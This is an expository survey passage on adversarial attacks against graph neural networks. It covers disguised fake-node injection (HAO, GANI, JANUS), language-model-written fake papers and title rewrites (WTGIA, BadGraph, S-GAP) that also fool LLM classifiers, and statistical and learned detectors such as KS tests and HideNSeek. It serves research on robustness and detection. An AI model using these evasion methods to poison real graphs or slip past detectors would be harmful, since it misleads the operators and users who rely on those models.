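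In the same simplified setting, Chen and colleagues also derive how different from the target a single fake node must be to flip the target's prediction. The required difference grows with the target's degree, its homophily, and the margin a classifier would have from the target's own features. Well-connected, typical nodes are therefore the easiest to protect, because a fake node that can flip their predictions must stand out the most. They suggest that defenders could add their own nodes to strengthen vulnerable ones.

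### A disguised fake node in the toy graph

Suppose a defence deletes every edge in the toy graph whose endpoints have a cosine similarity of 0 or less. Since no feature is negative, this is the same as the earlier rule that linked nodes must share a word. It again leaves the target linked only to n1, with a margin of +1.

The table shows what one fake node linked to the target can do. Each word can have a value of up to 3.

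| Fake node | Similarity to the target | Margin without the defence | Margin with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | +0.5 | +1 |
| (0, 0, 3, 3) | 0 | −0.8 | +1 |
| (1, 0, 3, 3) | 0.23 | −0.6 | −1 |
| (3, 0, 3, 3) | 0.58 | −0.2 | −0.33 |

The defence removes the undisguised fake node. Adding word 1 to the fake node raises its score from −6 to −5, which slightly weakens the attack on an undefended model, but the defence now keeps its edge. The disguised node does more damage with the defence than without it, because the defence removes n2 and n3, making the fake node one of three nodes in the average instead of one of five.

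A higher threshold makes the disguise only slightly harder. Most of the defences Chen and colleagues tested use a threshold of 0.1, and the fake node needs a value of only 0.43 for word 1 to pass it.

The disguise requires more fake nodes when features are binary. The node (1, 0, 1, 1) has a score of −1, and the attacker needs three copies of it to flip the prediction with the defence in place. Without the defence, two copies of (0, 0, 1, 1) are enough.

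### HAO: a reward for similarity

Chen and colleagues want an attack to keep the distribution of homophily close to the original. They don't enforce this as a strict rule, because a rule that removed every offending edge would remove all the fake nodes' edges. Instead, their Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) adds a reward to whatever loss the attacker already minimises:

$$\min_{G'} \; L_{\text{atk}}(G') \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w\ \text{fake}} h_w$$

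Here m is the number of fake nodes, $h_w$ is the homophily of fake node w, and λ sets the weight of similarity relative to damage. Homophily is differentiable, so the attacker can still use gradients.

In the toy graph, a fake node has only the target as a neighbour, so its homophily is its similarity to the target. The attacker minimises the undefended margin minus λ times this similarity. With λ below about 0.85, the best fake node is still (0, 0, 3, 3). At about 0.92, it is (1, 0, 3, 3). If λ is too large, the attack fails. At λ = 2, for example, the best fake node contains only word 1, which gives it a similarity of 1 to the target but does not flip the prediction. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 8 and kept only those that did not weaken the attack on their surrogate model.

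HAO can be added to existing injection attacks such as TDGIA. Chen and colleagues also designed new attacks that alternate between choosing links and adjusting features. In one of these, rewarding similarity when choosing links seemed to weaken the attack, so they applied the reward only when adjusting features.

### How much HAO helps, and against which models

Chen and colleagues tested 38 models on six graphs: Cora, CiteSeer, ogbn-arxiv, a graph of computer products that customers buy together, the citation graph from the KDD Cup, and a graph of Reddit posts. Three of the models are ordinary GNNs. The others use edge filters, adversarial training, rescaling of the nodes' vectors, or combinations of these. They trained all the models without the test nodes and kept the weights fixed during the attack. The attacker used a three-layer GCN as a surrogate.

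The attack budgets were large. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 fake nodes with up to 20 links each, enough to increase the number of edges by 23%.

The table gives test accuracy under attacks on all test nodes. Each entry in the filter and combination rows comes from whichever defence of that type did best, so it is the accuracy a defender would get by happening to pick the right model.

| Defence and attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
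|---|---|---|---|---|
| best edge filter, no attack | 85.74 | 74.85 | 93.17 | 70.77 |
| best edge filter, TDGIA | 83.44 | 74.76 | 88.32 | 64.49 |
| best edge filter, TDGIA with HAO | 56.95 | 60.91 | 74.77 | 49.36 |
| best combination, TDGIA | 85.72 | 75.26 | 91.40 | 70.97 |
| best combination, TDGIA with HAO | 79.45 | 72.51 | 90.42 | 63.57 |
| classifier that ignores edges | 61.75 | 65.55 | 84.14 | 52.49 |

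The filters stop most of the damage from attacks that don't use HAO. But against attacks that do, even the best filter does worse on all four graphs than a classifier that ignores edges and so can't be affected by fake nodes. The best combinations of defences do much better, and HAO lowers their scores by 1 to 7 points.

HAO also worked in attacks on 800 selected nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, 120 fake nodes optimised with PGD left GNNGuard's accuracy on the selected nodes at 69.19%, almost the same as without an attack. Adding HAO reduced it to 13.94%.

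The disguise makes the attack somewhat weaker against models that don't filter edges. On Cora, TDGIA reduced the accuracy of RobustGCN, which doesn't compare neighbours' features, to 71.34% without HAO and 73.38% with it. Adding HAO therefore lowered the average accuracy over all 38 models only slightly, from 66.86% to 65.22%. HAO helped other attacks more, and on ogbn-arxiv it lowered the average accuracy under the PGD attack from 54.23% to 45.05%.

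HAO even worked against filters on Chameleon, where linked pages usually have different labels. With HAO, one of the new attacks reduced the best filter's accuracy from 61.95% to 36.93%. This may be because HAO depends on features, not labels. Chameleon's average feature homophily is 0.62, slightly above Cora's 0.59, although its label homophily is only 0.26 and Cora's is 0.81. HAO's weakening of attacks was also clearer on this graph, where PGD left the average model at 38.00% accuracy with HAO and 33.24% without it.

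*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) confirms that HAO brings TDGIA's homophily distribution closer to the original, but reports that it works less well on discrete features than on continuous ones. It suggests that this is probably because HAO relies on the surrogate's gradients. Another possible reason, illustrated by the toy graph, is that an attacker can't add a small fraction of a word when features are binary.

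### GANI: copying the graph's statistics

An attack can preserve homophily and still be easy to spot. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, point out that many attacks give every fake node the same number of links, or give fake nodes continuous features in a graph where all other features are binary. Their attack imitates the real nodes' degrees and features directly:

1. For each fake node, pick a real node at random and copy its degree, up to twice the graph's average.
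2. Pick a class at random and give the fake node the words that occur most often in that class, as many as an average node has. For continuous features, each chosen word gets its average value among the nodes of that class that contain it.
3. Choose the links with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidate sets. The score is the number of nodes that a linear surrogate misclassifies. Ties go to the set that most reduces the share of real nodes' neighbours with the same label.

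The third step tends to reduce the kind of similarity that HAO preserves. The fake node looks like a typical member of its class, but the attack links it only to nodes of other classes.

GANI is a poisoning attack, so the figures below are for models that Fang and colleagues trained on the altered graph. The number of fake nodes was 5% of the number of real ones.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
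|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN accuracy, no attack | 83.60 | 72.87 | 85.36 | 86.49 |
| random links and features | 83.03 | 72.50 | 85.00 | 86.48 |
| GANI's links, random features | 79.46 | 70.66 | 81.48 | 83.56 |
| GANI | 77.25 | 70.27 | 80.82 | 83.92 |
| AUC of the detector DOMINANT | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

GANI lowers accuracy by only 2.6 to 6.4 points, and most of the damage comes from the choice of links. Imitating a class's features worked slightly better than using random features on three of the four graphs. Fang and colleagues held the competing attacks to the same limits, so these results don't show how much more damage an attacker without those limits could do.

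GCN-Jaccard, which removes edges between papers with few words in common, kept 78.35% accuracy on Cora, only slightly more than the ordinary GCN's 77.25%. The most frequent words in one class probably also occur in many papers of other classes, so most of the fake links pass the filter.

The last row of the table comes from DOMINANT, an anomaly detector that compresses the graph, reconstructs each node's links and features, and ranks nodes by the reconstruction error. The AUC is the probability that a random fake node gets a higher anomaly score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even when the list of most suspicious nodes was as long as the number of fake nodes, it contained none of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to notice.

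With an AUC of 0.20 on PubMed, however, the fake nodes looked much more normal than real ones, so a detector that flagged the least anomalous nodes would have an AUC of 0.80. Fake nodes of the same class are also exact copies of each other. On Cora, a 5% attack inserts about 124 fake nodes with at most seven different sets of words between them, so a search for duplicates would find them. Fang and colleagues mention that an attacker could add some randomness.

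### JANUS: learning what real nodes look like

*Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (2022) describes another approach, CANA, which can be added to existing injection attacks. It trains a network to distinguish the immediate surroundings of fake nodes from those of real nodes, while the attacker adjusts the fake nodes to fool both this network and the surrogate GNN.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue in *JANUS* that such methods consider only each fake node's surroundings, so fake nodes that are plausible individually could still form an unusual pattern together. JANUS is a black-box evasion attack that uses reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the rise in the victim model's loss, and adds two constraints.

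The local constraint compares the fake node's features with those of well-connected real nodes near the target. Zhang and colleagues use optimal transport, which measures how much one set of points must move to match another. For a single fake node, their formula reduces to the squared distance to the nearest sampled node, but in practice they use a smoothed version.

This resemblance differs from the kind HAO rewards. In the toy graph, with n1, n2 and n3 as the sample, an exact copy of n3 has a distance of 0 although it shares no words with the target. It lowers the undefended margin to 0.2. HAO's disguise doesn't reduce the distance. It changes the fake node from (0, 0, 3, 3) to (1, 0, 3, 3), which raises the squared distance to n3 from 13 to 14.

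The global constraint has two parts. A discriminator network learns to tell the altered subgraphs from real ones. The generator, which creates the fake node, also receives a random code, and a second network must recover this code from the resulting subgraph. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the injected structures follow the graph's high-level patterns. Recovering the code shows only that the code affects the subgraph, so any realism probably comes from the discriminator.

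With one fake node and one link, JANUS made a GCN misclassify 60.7% of targets on Cora and 66.9% on CiteSeer, compared with 39.1% and 50.3% for G2A2C, the next best attack. The table gives the percentage of nodes misclassified in larger attacks against GNNGuard and FLAG, a form of adversarial training.

| Attack | CiteSeer, GNNGuard | CiteSeer, FLAG | Products, GNNGuard | Products, FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
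| TDGIA | 45.8 | 43.7 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 48.9 | 44.0 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 49.6 | 47.9 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| JANUS | 60.4 | 50.5 | 93.2 | 98.1 |

In this test the attacker added 1,000 fake nodes to CiteSeer's 3,327 real ones, and 2,099 to the 10,494 in the sample of Amazon products. Even if each fake node looks ordinary, an operator would probably notice that the graph had grown by 20% to 30%. Tao and colleagues had inserted only one fake node, arguing that a single new follower is hard to notice, unlike many at once.

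Zhang and colleagues also applied Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and flags points that it can separate from the rest in few splits. On the product graph, its AUC was 0.90 against TDGIA with HAO and 0.48 against JANUS. HAO's poor result makes sense because cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a fake node can point in roughly the same direction as its target and still have extreme values. In the toy graph, (1, 0, 3, 3) passes the similarity filter, but a check for values above 1 would catch it.

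Unlike HAO, the constraints in JANUS don't seem to weaken the attack. On CiteSeer, the misclassification rate of an undefended GCN fell from 66.9% to 58.3% without the local constraint, to 52.6% without the global one, and to 43.2% without either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth makes the attack more effective, but a constraint can't improve the best possible attack, because an unconstrained attacker could choose the same fake node. The constraints more likely help the search by steering it towards realistic features. Lan and Yuan saw a similar effect when they steered TIRBA's features towards the average of a rival class to strengthen the attack, not to hide it.

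The comparison with other attacks doesn't show how much the disguise reduces an attack's success either. Zhang and colleagues report that G-NIA caused 40.5% of CiteSeer targets to be misclassified, while Tao and colleagues had reported 85.55% with one fake node and one link. Zhang and colleagues used a separately trained GCN to build G-NIA's attacks, which may explain much of the difference. An attacker who knows the model and can choose words freely may therefore do considerably more damage than JANUS.

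## When node features come from text

An attacker who adds a fake paper to a citation graph uploads a title and an abstract, which the defender's text encoder turns into a feature vector. Most injection attacks instead optimise the vector directly, even on graphs of papers. Some of the resulting vectors, such as (0, 0, 3, 3) in the toy graph, could not come from any text.

*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu et al., 2024) tested how well injection attacks work when the attacker has to supply text for the fake nodes. One of the encoders it used is GTR, a pretrained language model whose output vectors all have length 1. The usual limit on features only keeps each entry between the smallest and largest values in the graph, so it allows vectors that GTR could never output. Even among vectors of length 1, readable texts produce only a small part. The attacker also doesn't know which encoder the defender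 uses, and dense vectors would stand out in a graph with word-based features.

The experiments used Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The test papers were hidden during training, and the weights stayed fixed during the attack. The attacker had the whole graph and every label except those of the test papers. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 fake papers with up to 20 links each, the same large budget as in the HAO experiments. Lei and colleagues combined each way of producing text with five existing ways of choosing links.

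### Turning an optimised vector back into text

The most direct method is to run an ordinary injection attack and then reverse the encoder. Lei and colleagues did the reversal with Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs a text from its vector. They rescaled each fake vector to length 1 after every gradient step and had Vec2Text correct its reconstruction 20 times.

When Lei and colleagues encoded the reconstructed texts again, the average cosine similarity to the intended vectors was only 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed. Adding HAO, the reward for similarity to neighbours, raised these values to 0.67 and 0.59, because it pulls the fake vectors towards those of real papers. HAO also makes the vectors less effective as an attack, so a larger weight does not always help. With one way of choosing links on Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 71.4% without HAO, 65.8% at the default weight and 77.3% at five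 times that weight.

The texts were unusable in either case. One fake machine-learning paper mentions "some of the relays of the past few years: Trumpet Jam's sinus". With HAO, the vocabulary fits the field better, but the sentences still make no sense.

### Asking a language model for misleading text

Lei and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to write the fake papers, using three kinds of prompt. The first asked for a paper unlike those it would be linked to, the second for a paper outside all the graph's topics, and the third for a paper that could belong to every topic at once. Given the second prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote an abstract on martial arts in Japanese history for a graph of machine-learning papers. The attack then chose the links for each fake paper.

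The table gives the GCN's accuracy with GTR features under the most damaging combination of prompt and links. Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, so garbled text has high perplexity. The first row gives the perplexity of the real papers.

| Fake papers | Cora accuracy | Cora perplexity | PubMed accuracy | PubMed perplexity |
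|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.2 | 110 | 87.9 | 31 |
| optimised vectors without text | 31.1 | – | 38.3 | – |
| vectors turned into text | 71.4 | 624 | 59.0 | 503 |
| the same with HAO | 65.7 | 547 | 58.6 | 348 |
| text from prompts | 80.8 | 21 | 75.4 | 8 |

On Cora, the optimised vectors lowered the GCN's accuracy by 56 points. The best text for the same encoder lowered it by 21 points but was unreadable, and the readable text lowered it by six. Results from vector space alone can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker who has to write the papers could achieve. The prompted texts probably do little harm because GPT-3.5 has no information about which changes the GCN is sensitive to. These texts are also much more predictable than real abstracts, which a defender could check for.

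### Writing around chosen words

Binary word features make the way back to text much easier. A vector with a 1 in 30 places is a list of 30 words, and any text that contains those words and no others from the vocabulary has exactly that vector. Lei and colleagues built their most successful attack, WTGIA, on this idea, with a vocabulary of 500 words:

1. Start with an empty fake paper and use gradients to switch on the most damaging words, up to a limit.
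2. Ask a language model for a title and abstract that contain these words, within a length limit of about 300 words for Cora.
3. Keep the other vocabulary words out. With the open model Llama 3, the attacker can block them while the model generates text. With GPT-3.5, the attacker can only request the wanted words.
4. Check which words are missing, ask for corrections, and keep the version that contains the most requested words.

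Lei and colleagues dropped the rule that a fake paper may combine only words that appear together in some real paper, because 97% of word pairs in Cora appear together in at least one.

When given 30 words to include, about as many as an average Cora paper contains, Llama 3 used 93% of them and GPT-3.5 used 84%. Averaged over the five ways of choosing links, the Llama texts reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to 47.1%, almost as far as the vectors themselves did (46.5%). The Llama texts had a perplexity of 90, lower than that of real Cora papers, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. One abstract describes feeding sequences into "a hierarchical neural line", which a specialist would probably question.

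A larger word limit made the attack stronger in vector space but not in text. The table shows this for GPT-3.5 on Cora.

| Words requested | Share that GPT-3.5 used | Perplexity | Accuracy, vectors | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 54 | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| 50 | 81% | 43 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| 75 | 66% | 39 | 37.2 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 53% | 36 | 36.7 | 47.1 |

GPT-3.5 used about 25, 40, 50 and 53 of the requested words (the product of the first two columns). Its limit seems to be around 50 words per abstract. When asked for more, it presumably keeps the words that fit together most easily instead of the most damaging ones, so the text becomes more fluent and the attack weaker.

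The word limit also matters against a defence that deletes edges between unlike nodes. Suppose the target contains k vocabulary words, the fake paper contains m, and they share a. Their cosine similarity is $a/\sqrt{km}$, so to exceed a threshold c the fake paper needs more than $c\sqrt{km}$ shared words, which leaves at most

$$m - c\sqrt{km}$$

words for the attack. With k = m = 30 and c = 0.1, about three shared words are enough and 27 remain. Real attacks were harder, probably because one fake paper has to resemble up to 20 different targets. Against EGNNGuard, a version of GNNGuard with this threshold, vectors with 30 words lowered accuracy on Cora from 84.7% to 79.2% at best. A drop of ten points took about 75 words, close to the 85 in the wordiest real paper.

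### When the defender encodes the text differently

A defender can choose an encoder after the attacker has published the fake papers. Lei and colleagues encoded the same WTGIA texts with GTR and trained a GCN on those features. The accuracies are averages over the five ways of choosing links, for texts generated by Llama 3.

| GCN | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| word features, no attack | 86.5 | 75.9 | 86.4 |
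| word features, WTGIA | 47.1 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| GTR features, no attack | 87.2 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| GTR features, WTGIA | 79.2 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

Changing the encoder removed most of the damage on Cora and CiteSeer and about half of it on PubMed. The texts that Vec2Text reconstructed from GTR vectors had almost no effect on a GCN with word features, because they contained few of the 500 vocabulary words. They also did not transfer reliably to another language-model encoder. With one method of choosing links on Cora, a GCN attacked with these texts had 65.7% accuracy using GTR and 85.1% using Sentence-BERT. Attacks in vector space avoid this problem by implicitly assuming that attacker and defender use the same encoder.

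Tests in vector space can also make a defence look better than it is. Rescaling each node's vector works well against optimised vectors, which often have abnormal lengths. It helps less against vectors that come from actual text, which usually have normal lengths. On PubMed, rescaling raised accuracy under one WTGIA attack only from 43.9% to 51.2%.

A defender can also do without a GNN and ask a language model to classify each paper from its text and a sample of its neighbours' texts. When the prompt contained no labelled examples, WTGIA lowered this classifier's accuracy from 78.6% to 74.8% on Cora, from 69.2% to 67.7% on CiteSeer and from 89.8% to 89.3% on PubMed. If an attack did more harm, the defender could leave out the neighbours, which made no difference to accuracy on PubMed but lowered it by about ten points on the other two graphs. On the clean Cora graph, the language model was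 less accurate than a GCN, which classified 86.5% of the test papers correctly. The fake papers were designed to fool a GCN with word features, so the test doesn't show how well the language model would resist texts written to fool it.

### An attacker with few labels

WTGIA needs a good surrogate model. The attacker in *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had much less information, with labels for a small set of nodes that were neither targets nor part of the victim's training data. The attacker could add 5, 10 or 20 fake nodes per target, each with one link. Their text had to fit the graph's subject and stay within a normal length.

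The ATAG-LLM attack prompts GPT-4o mini in three ways. The first prompt asks for text unlike the target's, the second asks for text that also resembles examples far from the target, and the third asks for text that blends those examples and reuses their keywords. The attack keeps the candidate whose encoding is least similar to those of the target and its most important neighbours. The table gives the percentage of targets that each attack flipped with five fake nodes. Both graphs consist of Amazon products. TDGIA inserts vectors without text.

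| Attack | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 40.4 | 16.7 | 39.0 | 5.1 |
| WTGIA | 16.6 | 14.4 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| arbitrary text on the subject | 25.6 | 29.0 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| ATAG-LLM | 25.1 | 33.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 |

On the book graph, ATAG-LLM did no better against the GCN than arbitrary text from a language model. Lyu and colleagues suggest that long book descriptions let even an unguided model stray far from the target. For the fitness products, whose titles have about 22 words, the guidance more than doubled the success rate.

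The filter in EGNNGuard helped the attacker in both ATAG-LLM comparisons. Fluent text on the right subject apparently passes the filter, which may remove some genuine neighbours instead, as in the toy graph. The budget also favours the attacker, because an average fitness product has at most about eight links and 20 fake neighbours far outnumber the real ones. Those 20 flipped 91.1% of the GCN's targets. When fake nodes could link only to a target's neighbours, five of them flipped 32.1%.

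### Rewriting the text of existing nodes

Editing existing text alone seems to do limited harm to GNNs with language-model encoders. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) applied three text attacks from language research to every node's text and then trained the model on the altered text, so its results are for poisoning. The strongest of the three had no effect on PubMed, but reduced performance by 3.3 points on ogbn-arxiv, 6.6 on Cora and 8.1 on a product graph. The paper's own attack instead adds fake nodes whose features it draws from real nodes of a chosen class. Those features come from real texts, but a fake paper that used one of those texts would be a copy of an existing paper.

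Choosing which words to replace by their effect on the graph may work better than a general text attack. IMDGA (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*) masks words in the target's text and measures how the predictions for the target and its neighbours change. It averages each word's effect over different combinations of other masked words, since a word may matter only when a synonym is also masked. A language model then suggests replacements that fit the context, and the attack picks those that most reduce the gap between the two leading classes across the neighbourhood. It then deletes edges that support the current prediction.

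*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BadGraph, an attack that needs no access to the victim model. For each target paper, BadGraph finds papers with very different vectors and has a language model pick the least related one. It links the target to that paper and deletes the target's edge to its most closely related neighbour. The language model then rewrites the target's title, keeping some of the original words and adding a keyword from the unrelated paper. The table gives accuracy on Cora for the two GNNs, which use Sentence-BERT features, and for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that classifies papers from a prompt.

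| Victim | No attack | Title only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.0 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 25.6 | 67.0 | 17.0 |

GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbors' vectors, which probably makes it more sensitive than the GCN to a new title. DeepSeek-V3 relies mostly on the target's text, so the language models that withstood fake papers in Lei and colleagues' tests may be easy to mislead by editing that text. Some apparent errors after a title change may be correct answers, though, because the prompt tells the attacking model to fit the title to another class.

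Some newer models train a language model to use both the text and the graph. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of them without changing their weights or querying them. One language model decides which part of the target's meaning to keep and which foreign meaning to add. Another writes the text and chooses the edges. A surrogate GNN then scores the result to guide the next attempt. The attacker could either insert one fake node with at most two links, or revise the target's text and change up to two of its edges. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets flipped.

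| Change | LLaGA | RGLM | TEA-GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fake node | 6.0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| target's edges only | 27.1 | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| target's text only | 15.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| target's text and edges | 45.0 | 49.2 | 50.7 |

The fake node looked the most genuine of the changes but was the least effective. A language model rated how plausible each link was, given the texts of the two nodes it joined. On Cora, it gave a high rating to 69% of the fake nodes' links, compared with 67% of real citations. For the combined edits to text and edges, the figure was 45%.

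## Whether an attack is noticeable and whether the true label survives

An attacker's budget is a proxy for two conditions, that a defender does not notice the change and that the target's true label stays the same. With images, a small enough change to the pixels usually meets both, and anyone can check by looking at the picture. Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, and a change to a graph can meet one condition but not the other.

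Suppose that in the toy graph d has a single link, to another node e. An attacker replaces the edges target–n1 and d–e with target–d and n1–e. All four nodes keep their number of links, so a check on degrees would not detect the change, but the target's margin falls to −0.25. The target may also no longer belong to class A, since two of its three neighbours now contain the words of class B. If an attacker instead linked the target to a hundred typical class A nodes, any operator would notice, but the target's true label would only become more certain.

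### Comparing the statistics of two graphs

Nettack's degree test assumes that degrees roughly follow a power law. Later work often uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which needs no such assumption. For every number x, it compares the share of nodes with at most x links in the original graph and in the altered one. The largest gap between the two shares is the statistic D. For two graphs of N nodes each, the test reports a difference at the usual 5% level when

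$$D > 1.36\sqrt{2/N}$$

In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) applied this test to degrees and to clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that link to each other. If a paper has three neighbours and one pair of them is linked, the coefficient is 1/3. A false citation to a distant paper adds three pairs, none linked, so the coefficient drops to 1/6. A third version of the test compares the homophily values of Chen and colleagues.

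Hussain and colleagues increased the number of changed edges until the degree test or the clustering test detected a difference. The table gives the largest percentage of edges that each attack could change without being detected by either test. Their own attack, Structack, uses only the graph's edges. It picks nodes with few edges and connects those whose positions in the graph are least similar.

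| Attack | CiteSeer | Cora | Cora-ML | Political blogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.4 |
| DICE | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| random added edges | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Metattack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | – |
| Structack, lowest degrees | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

On Cora, PGD did more damage than any other attack in the study, and it could change three times as many edges as the random attack before the tests detected the changes. These tests therefore do little to make a strong attack harder.

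The last row follows from how many papers change degree. This study's version of Cora has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, and the degree test detects a change once about 96 papers have moved past the same degree. Structack links pairs of papers that have only one link each, which moves both from one link to two. Adding 0.75% more edges (38) moves 76 papers, which is too few to detect, while adding 1% (50) moves 100 and is detected. The same calculation gives the right limit on the other four graphs. An attacker who knew this could add about four times as many edges by spreading them over papers with one, two, three and four links, and even more by deleting edges elsewhere to balance the counts.

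### Attackers who choose edges to pass the test

In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker gains by adapting to the measure used to detect the attack. They examined three KS tests, on degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily, and Nettack's comparison of degrees. Their adaptive attacker first runs PGD with four times the allowed budget to get a pool of candidate edges. It then adds edges from this pool one at a time, always choosing the edge that keeps the measure lowest, until it has used up the allowed budget.

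On Cora, with budgets from 4% to 20% of the edges, this lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy. Against the clustering test and Nettack's measure, it did more damage than plain PGD, presumably because PGD had not chosen the best edges.

The measures also missed small attacks. Their scores stayed near zero until the adaptive attacker had increased the number of edges by about 5% to 12%, depending on the measure, and none reached the 5% significance level when the increase was below 10%. On Cora, a 5% increase is 264 edges, enough to give five false links to each of 52 papers. A test on the whole graph can miss this local damage because it averages over thousands of untouched nodes.

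Jo and colleagues treat vulnerability to manipulation and insensitivity to small attacks as separate faults in a measure of noticeability. An adaptive attack can sharply lower a measure yet leave it high enough to raise suspicion, while another measure can resist manipulation but react only to large attacks.

The 10% figure is somewhat unfair to Nettack, whose rule stops the attack when the statistic Λ reaches about 0.004. The 5% level corresponds to 3.84, almost a thousand times as high. The stricter rule would halt an attack much earlier, but it seems to weaken the attack little. Mujkanovic and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, point out that enforcing the degree test barely changed the attack's strength in Zügner and Günnemann's experiments.

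### Scoring single edges

Jo and colleagues propose a measure called HideNSeek, which looks at edges one by one. Its main part is LEO, a learnable edge scorer that estimates how likely each edge is to have belonged to the original graph:

1. Three modules score each pair of nodes. The first is a GNN that runs on the altered graph. The second is a GNN that infers its own graph and runs on that, so false edges should affect it less. The third compares the two nodes' features directly.
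2. A small network decides how much weight each module gets for this pair, and LEO adds up the weighted scores.
3. Training treats all existing edges as genuine and an equal number of random unlinked pairs as false. Some of the existing edges come from the attacker, so each round of training leaves out those with the lowest scores.

HideNSeek then combines the scores into an AUC, the probability that a random original edge scores higher than a random attack edge. Suppose three original edges score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and one attack edge scores 0.5. The original edge scores higher in two of the three comparisons, so the AUC is 0.67. The AUC depends only on how the two groups rank against each other, so it does not shrink towards zero just because there are few attack edges.

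The table gives the AUC of LEO and four simpler scorers against PGD, which changed 10% of the edges. Three of the simpler scorers are logistic regressions on the properties that existing tests use. LastFM Asia is a social network of music listeners, with labels from 18 classes.

| Edge scorer | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | LastFM Asia | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarity of features | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
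| degrees | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| clustering coefficients | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| homophily | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| LEO | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Across five attacks and six graphs, LEO beat all eleven competitors in 23 of 28 cases. Three of the five exceptions are in this table. On Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked pages tend to differ, node degrees alone detected PGD's edges better than LEO did. But LEO never did badly, whereas no simple scorer worked everywhere, and an operator doesn't know in advance which one will suit the attack.

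Against an adaptive attacker, HideNSeek's score fell less than the scores of older measures, and HideNSeek's score was already substantial when the attacker had added only 2% of the edges. But the adaptive attacker was weak in the main version of this experiment, because the edges had already been chosen by PGD and the attacker chose only the order in which to add them. An attacker who used LEO's gradients to find edges that look genuine would be a harder test.

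The same idea works for features. Jo and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct the feature matrix of Cora and used its output to judge which words belong. Against word changes from Metattack, this scorer had an AUC of about 0.94, while a score based on Nettack's co-occurrence test had 0.72 to 0.77. Against RWCS, the attack from *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, the co-occurrence score had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.63, barely better than chance, while the learned scorer's AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.94 as the attack grew. RWCS can give words fractional values in a graph where all other entries are 0 or 1, so a good detector should spot it easily.

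### What the defender has to compare with

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a defender against poisoning may have no clean graph for comparison. A person, by contrast, can judge an altered image without seeing the original. Even a defender who has the clean graph and sees that the degrees have shifted does not know which edges to remove. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that noticeability should depend on what a defender can observe. GNNGuard, for example, acts on individual edges and needs no earlier graph. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues sets only basic limits, and they expect attackers to add constraints when defenders develop better detectors. Each constraint may help an attack against one defence but weaken it against others.

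HideNSeek meets only part of this objection. LEO trains on the altered graph alone, but computing the final AUC requires knowing which edges the attacker added, so HideNSeek can grade an attack only afterwards, in research. An operator gets just the edge scores, which can still help. Jo and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring edges from attacked graphs before training, and this produced more accurate models than other filters did. For MedianGCN, a GNN that takes medians instead of averages, the gain over the next best filter was up to 12.4%.

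In an evasion attack, the operator usually still has the earlier graph used to train the model, which makes some checks much easier. In a citation network, a published paper's reference list should not change, so the operator can compare the old and new edge lists and find every modified edge between old papers. This requires no statistical test, and preserving the degree distribution does not help the attacker. In a social network, old accounts gain and lose friends every day, so the same comparison returns thousands of legitimate changes along with the attacker's.

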